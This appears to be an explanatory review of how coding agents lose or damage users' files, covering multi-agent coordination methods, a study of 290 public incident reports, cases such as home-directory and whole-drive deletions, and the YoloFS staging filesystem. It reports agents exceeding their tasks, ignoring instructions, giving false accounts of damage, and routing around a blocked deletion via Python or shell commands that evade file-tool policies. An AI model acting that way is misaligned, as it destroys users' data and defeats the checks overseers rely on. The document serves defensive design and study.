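A lock prevents lost updates by making other agents wait until the agent holding it has finished. Cursor's developers tried locks with many agents that coordinated through a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. The developers then let agents read freely but made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent's last read. Lin describes this approach as simpler and more robust, although the agents then began to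 avoid difficult tasks.

Lyu and colleagues tested these approaches on ten pairs of office and server-management tasks, chosen because the two tasks in each pair conflicted. They ran each pair ten times with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without coordination, only 13% of the runs ended in a state that the two agents could have reached by working one after the other. None of the pairs was typical of everyday work, so the result doesn't show how often agents fail in general.

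| Method | Speed compared with working in turn | Text processed by the model, compared with working in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locks | 1.04 times | Substantially more |
| Abort and start again after a conflict | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| Notify the affected agent, which repairs its work | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

The third method, the paper's own, came within about 5% of the correctness of working in turn. The failures occurred when an agent got the notice but misjudged whether the change mattered. That may be acceptable for accidental changes, but against an attacker a notice is weaker than a refusal by the harness, because a prompt injection might make the model ignore it.

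Another common method is to give each agent a separate copy of the project. Git can do this with worktrees, which are additional working directories for the same repository. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls them the safest default when several sessions change code at once. While a session is in a worktree, Claude Code prevents its file tools from editing the main copy and blocks shell commands unless it can confirm that they will stay out of the main copy.

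Separate copies postpone the conflict until somebody combines them, and doing so carelessly can lose work. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) had two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents each build the same accounting program in their own directory, then kept the later version of any file that both had written. The second agent's main server file silently replaced the first agent's. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the combined programs averaged 0.46, compared with 0.54 for a single agent. Two agents that shared a workspace and claimed files before writing them averaged 0.67.

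Cho and Lee also estimate how often agents will choose the same file. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is

1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K).

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% for two agents and 81% for four. The real figure is probably higher, because agents on the same task tend to pick the same files.

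Liu and colleagues compared worktrees with STORM's version checks on 16 Python projects. The benchmark's designers had removed the projects' code but kept the tests. The table gives the average share of tests passed per project.

| Model | One agent | Up to four agents in worktrees | Up to four agents with STORM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
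| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM did better than worktrees with all three models, but on this measure it beat a single agent only with Sonnet. Its lead came partly from the version check and partly from the short comments it requires agents to leave explaining their changes. Without those comments, Sonnet's score fell to 70.9%.

Merging can preserve both agents' text. *Aegis OS* compares the original file, the current one and the agent's version, combines changes to different lines, and cancels the whole update if two changes conflict. But a merge can keep every line and still produce a broken program, for example when one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name. *Aegis OS* therefore runs a test command on the agent's copy before changing the user's files. The command catches only errors that the project's tests or compiler can detect.

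## Files lost by accident: 290 reports about coding agents

Files can also disappear when only the agent is touching them. Zhong and colleagues presented the largest collection of such cases in 2026 at SOSP, an operating systems conference. They gathered 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused their access to files or a harness failed to control that access properly. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue trackers, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code with 97 reports and Codex with 61. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

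The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated exploits, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They do not report how often the agent's labels matched their own.

Because people choose what to post, these counts don't show how often agents lose files or which product is safest. Claude Code has 97 reports and Copilot has 28, but the products differ in how many people use them and where those people complain.

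### What the reports describe

The percentages below cover the 207 incidents and exploits, leaving out reports where the answer is unknown.

| Question | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files (44%), deleted them (39%), leaked secrets (17%) |
| Did the harm reach beyond the project? | Yes, in 42% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong (68%), acknowledged the harm (21%), gave a false account (11%) |
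| When did the user notice? | Immediately (83%), later (10%), not at all (8%) |
| Could the user recover the data? | Not all of it (40%), with considerable effort (29%), easily (31%) |

Nearly a quarter of these reports are demonstrations of attacks, so the figures cover more than accidents. Security researchers reported the cases that the affected user never noticed, which typically involved stolen credentials. The 83% who noticed immediately are probably overrepresented, because people have to notice a loss before they can post about it.

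The causes overlap, and a single report can appear in several rows of the next table.

| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
| --- | --- |
| The model pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| The model went beyond the task | 50 |
| The model used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
| The model ignored an instruction | 38 |
| An instruction had dropped out of the model's context | 28 |
| A shell command got around a policy on file tools | 77 |
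| A filter judged a command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
| A sandbox blocked legitimate work or left files inside it exposed | 41 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| An approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

Overall, the harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user's review to 105. The harness may rank first partly because the 83 weaknesses include complaints about sandboxes that wouldn't start and prompts that kept returning.

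The 27 cases of incorrect tool use most resemble the older filesystem flaws. The command may have a reasonable purpose, but the shell or the filesystem interprets it differently than intended, so it acts on the wrong files.

### A file called `~`

In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead. The kernel treats `~` as an ordinary file name, but before running a command, a Unix shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with the path of the home directory. For a user called Ana, whose project contains such a file, the results are as follows.

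| Text in the command | Path the program receives | What it refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `~` | `/home/ana` | Ana's home directory |
| `"~"` | `~` | The file in the project |
| `./~` | `./~` | The file in the project |

*SC2088*, a documentation page for the shell script checker ShellCheck, warns about the opposite mistake, in which a programmer quotes a tilde and expects the shell to expand it. The two mistakes can combine when a quoted path leaves a stray directory called `~` in a project and an unquoted attempt to remove it deletes the home directory instead. Zhong and colleagues list a closely matching report in which the agent itself had created the `~` directory.

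A file tool that receives the path as data, with no shell in between, would have deleted the stray file. If the harness had expanded the tilde itself, a path policy could have refused the expanded path because it was outside the workspace. An operation that deletes only files would also have failed on a directory.

A better-known loss in December 2025 looks similar but may have a different cause. A user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains that the resulting command listed three project directories and then `~/`. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's later explanation, based on the user's log, that it had "accidentally included" the home directory. Here the shell ran the command as written, and that explanation doesn't show why the model added `~/`.

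A simple filter can catch both accidents because a model that makes this mistake usually doesn't disguise the command. Shelley's *bashtool*, a change to a coding agent's shell tool, blocks recursive deletion when the target is the home directory, the root directory or `.git`. But after a refusal, a model may try another command to finish its task. In one of the 290 reports, Codex blocked a deletion command and the agent used Python to delete the files instead.

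### Quotation marks that meant a whole drive

In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a forum report from early 2026, a Windows user lost more than 350 GB. When the user asked what had happened, the agent said it had been trying to remove a folder called `US` that it had created by mistake. The log showed the command going through the top level of the drive, deleting what it could and printing "Access is denied" for protected files.

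Cursor staff later attributed such losses to differences between two Windows shells. The agent works in PowerShell but passes the deletion to the older `cmd`, which interprets quotation marks and backslashes differently, so a folder's path can be read as the root of the drive. The command also included an option that suppresses confirmation, and Cursor had no filesystem sandbox on Windows to limit the damage.

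The user had turned on both File-Deletion Protection and External-File Protection. Staff explained that these settings cover Cursor's own file tools but not terminal commands. A log in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* shows the same gap. It records that the user accepted the deletion of one file through the file tool, but no user decision for the shell command that emptied the drive.

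The fault remained in later versions. *Agent wiped D* describes the loss of about 80 GB with Cursor 3.17.21 and a different model. The agent couldn't delete a downloaded program that was still running, so it tried a recursive deletion with incorrect quoting. Cursor staff said they were tracking the bug but couldn't give a date for a fix. They also recommended file-deletion protection, although their colleagues had already explained that it doesn't cover shell commands. Users of Google's Antigravity have reported similar losses, and *CRITICAL BUG* attributes one to the agent misreading a path.

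Asking for approval might not have prevented the first loss, because the command appeared to name only the folder `US`. A deletion tool could avoid the problem by passing the path directly to the operating system, without a second shell to reinterpret it. It could also resolve the path first and refuse to delete the root of a drive. If a harness must use the shell, it needs to restrict what the resulting process can delete, because checking the command's text won't show how another program will interpret it.

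### The Gemini CLI loss of July 2025

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records another loss, dated 21 July 2025, that isn't among the 290 reports. The user, named as product manager Anuraag Gupta, asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. Gemini replied that it couldn't rename its own working folder, and proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.

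According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the command to create the folder failed, but Gemini continued as if it had succeeded. It then ran a series of commands to move files into the missing folder, and the files disappeared.

Gupta's explanation, which he wrote with the help of AI, depends on how the move command treats its destination. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If nothing exists there, the command renames the file to the destination's name. When several files are moved one after another to the same missing folder, each move can therefore overwrite the previous file, leaving only the last.

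Programmers disputed this account in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. One pointed out that the Windows command refuses to move several files to a single file name, so the wildcard move that Gemini used should have stopped with an error. Another noted that the last file should have remained under the missing folder's name, but the directory listing showed no such file. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that Gupta's original post is no longer on GitHub. The overwriting explanation is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

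The rule is a hazard even if it didn't cause this loss. Commenters showed that the Linux move command fails when given several files and a missing folder, but renames a single file to the folder's name. Adding a slash after the destination makes the command fail in that case too. The command also has an option that always treats the destination as a folder, and another that prevents overwriting. A file tool could make both the default and return each file's new location, so that the agent doesn't have to assume the move worked.

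### Other rules that agents got wrong

In several more of the 290 reports, a path or file behaved differently than the agent expected. The last column gives an interface that could have prevented the loss or warned about it.

| Loss | Rule the agent missed | Safer interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor wiped an F: drive instead of a nested project folder | PowerShell can treat square brackets in a path as a pattern | Takes every path literally |
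| Claude Code deleted Windows profile folders while removing copies of a project | Recursive deletion can follow junctions to other folders | Removes a junction without entering it |
| Anthropic's Cowork copied empty iCloud placeholders, then deleted 110 legal documents | A placeholder doesn't contain the file's data | Reports files that aren't fully on the computer |
| Claude Code emptied a project instead of its build folder | A relative path depends on the working directory, which had changed after an interruption | Shows the full path before deleting |
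| OpenCode deleted all the project folders on a K: drive | Windows reserves the name `nul` for a device | Rejects reserved names |

The junction case is an example of link following without an attacker. The project contained links for ordinary reasons, and the deletion followed them. Rust's developers had to prevent the same thing in their function for deleting directory trees, although they were worried about someone swapping in a link.

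### When the command does what it says

Many other losses were unrelated to how a shell or filesystem interprets a path. One agent deleted years of teaching materials that the user wanted archived. Another was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but deleted the whole project's code. Agents also discarded uncommitted work with Git commands that worked as documented.

*Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, describes a borderline case from April 2026. Claude Code reportedly moved 1,500 files into a subfolder, then deleted the parent folder and the moved files with it. Both paths referred to the locations they appeared to, and the error was in the plan. A tool could warn that a folder still contains recently moved files, but it couldn't generally determine whether the user wants to keep them.

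Written instructions didn't reliably prevent these errors either. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the harness had shortened a long conversation to make room, and the instruction was no longer in the model's context. A more capable model wouldn't solve the second problem by itself, because it can't follow an instruction that isn't in its context.

### Approval fatigue

A harness can ask the user to approve every risky command, but a session may produce hundreds of prompts. Users who tire of the prompts approve them without reading or turn them off, a problem known as approval fatigue. One user repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts. Another chose "allow always" during a software installation, and Gemini CLI then deleted documents, downloads and desktop files from the home directory.

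Approval prompts are often hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a word in a file in one test, it wrapped the edit in a longer script that also checked for errors and searched the result. Choosing "don't ask again" would have allowed every later edit with the same program, whatever the file. The longest command Codex generated in their tests had 330 characters.

Strict rules can backfire too. A Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An agent can safely ask less often only if the user can undo what it does between questions.

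### Why Git, overlays and sandboxes weren't enough

Existing tools already offer some forms of undo or protection.

| Approach | What it provides | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Git | Earlier versions of files the user has committed | Ignored files, files outside the repository, and the history itself if the agent deletes `.git` |
| Filesystems with snapshots, such as ZFS | An earlier state of a whole area of the disk | The user's own later changes, which a rollback may discard |
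| OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem that keeps changes in a separate layer | Unchanged originals underneath | Individual commands, because one layer combines all their changes |
| A sandbox | Protection for files outside its boundary | Every writable file inside it |

The owner of the wiped D: drive had most project files in Git but lost 19 days of other work, including files that Git was set to ignore. In another report, Claude Code deleted a repository's `.git` directory, along with at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else. One Gemini CLI user's local Git history survived only in a ZFS snapshot. But people with data on another filesystem have to move it before they can use ZFS.

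OverlayFS comes close to what an agent needs, but renaming a file copies its entire contents into the upper layer, even though they haven't changed. Keeping the result of each command separately also requires stacking a new layer every time, which slows later lookups.

### Staging changes with YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that stages an agent's changes, meaning it keeps them separate from the real files until the user accepts them. YoloFS sits on top of the user's existing filesystem. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their root, so every file access goes through it, however the agent worded the command.

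YoloFS keeps the contents of new and changed files in a separate store. An override tree in memory maps each affected path to a staged file, a file in the real filesystem, or nothing. If a path isn't in the tree, the agent sees the real file. A journal on disk records each change and what the path mapped to before.

Suppose Ana's folder contains `draft.txt` and `old.txt`. The agent deletes `old.txt` and renames `draft.txt` to `report.txt`.

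| Step | What YoloFS does | Agent's view | Real folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes `old.txt` | Marks `old.txt` as absent and records the deletion | `draft.txt` | `draft.txt`, `old.txt` |
| The agent renames `draft.txt` | Points `report.txt` to the real `draft.txt`, marks `draft.txt` as absent and records the rename | `report.txt` | `draft.txt`, `old.txt` |
| Ana rejects the changes | Clears the tree, the store and the journal | `draft.txt`, `old.txt` | `draft.txt`, `old.txt` |
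| Or Ana accepts them | Deletes `old.txt` and renames the real `draft.txt` | `report.txt` | `report.txt` |

The rename copies no data, so it takes no longer for a large file. If it had replaced another file, that file would still be in the real folder until Ana accepted the change. Staging would therefore have protected the files in the tilde accident and in the sequence of moves that Gupta described. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, and the Gemini CLI and Cursor losses happened on Windows.

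By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. This addresses the 68% of cases in which the agent carried on unaware. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS records the return in its journal without erasing the abandoned changes, so the agent can go forward again and the user can see what it tried. The agent cannot accept its own changes into the real filesystem.

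Staging can't undo a read, so YoloFS also asks for permission when a command first tries to reach a sensitive path. The user can allow reads in a folder, require a prompt before each write, or block access completely. A rule applies to everything in the folder unless a more specific rule overrides it. YoloFS pauses the command at that file access while the user decides, and denies the request if the user doesn't answer in time. The prompt names the file and the operation, so the user doesn't have to work them out from the command.

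### Tests of undo and permission

To test whether agents could recognise damage, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. A code formatter deleted documentation, for example, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In some projects the destructive code was in a script the agent could read, while in others it was hidden in a compiled program. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS, and gave it no extra instruction to look for damage.

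Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the files in 8. In the remaining 3, it accepted the changes as part of the task. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal. The files stayed safe because the changes still needed the user's approval, but a user could also mistake such changes for part of the task and approve them.

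The projects were deliberately small, with 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to notice. In a large project, a legitimate build may change thousands of files, and one unwanted deletion would be harder to spot in the list. The result is therefore better evidence that a list of changes can help than of how often it will.

They also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting. Some paths led outside the project or went through a symbolic link.

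| Harness | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code, but Codex needed no more of them and completed every task. The test program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could. The results therefore show how often a harness interrupts, but not whether people make better decisions when a prompt names a file.

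In a test based on Linux kernel development, YoloFS performed about as well as the ordinary filesystem beneath it, apart from the 3.5 seconds it took to apply more than 100,000 staged files at the end. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS in this test. In a separate test, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots.

### What staging cannot undo

Once an agent has read a password and sent it to a model or a website, restoring files doesn't make it secret again. YoloFS can only block the read beforehand, and it may not prompt for permission to read a secret in a project folder the user has opened to the agent. It also doesn't cover changes to online databases or cloud services.

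Staging also postpones the user's decision until the end of the session. Reviewing one list of changed files is easier than judging hundreds of commands, but a user who accepts a long list without reading it can still lose data.

The user may also edit a file while the agent's version is waiting to be accepted. The paper leaves merging concurrent work to other systems, so accepting the staged copy could overwrite the user's newer edit, just as one agent can overwrite another's update. A version check at the moment of acceptance would catch this.

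Finally, YoloFS protects only file operations that go through it. The researchers connected it to the harnesses by redirecting the agent's commands, and they told the agents to use the shell in the 112 tasks, so the results don't show how well it would work with a harness's own file tools. If those tools wrote directly to the real filesystem, their changes would bypass the staging and the undo.
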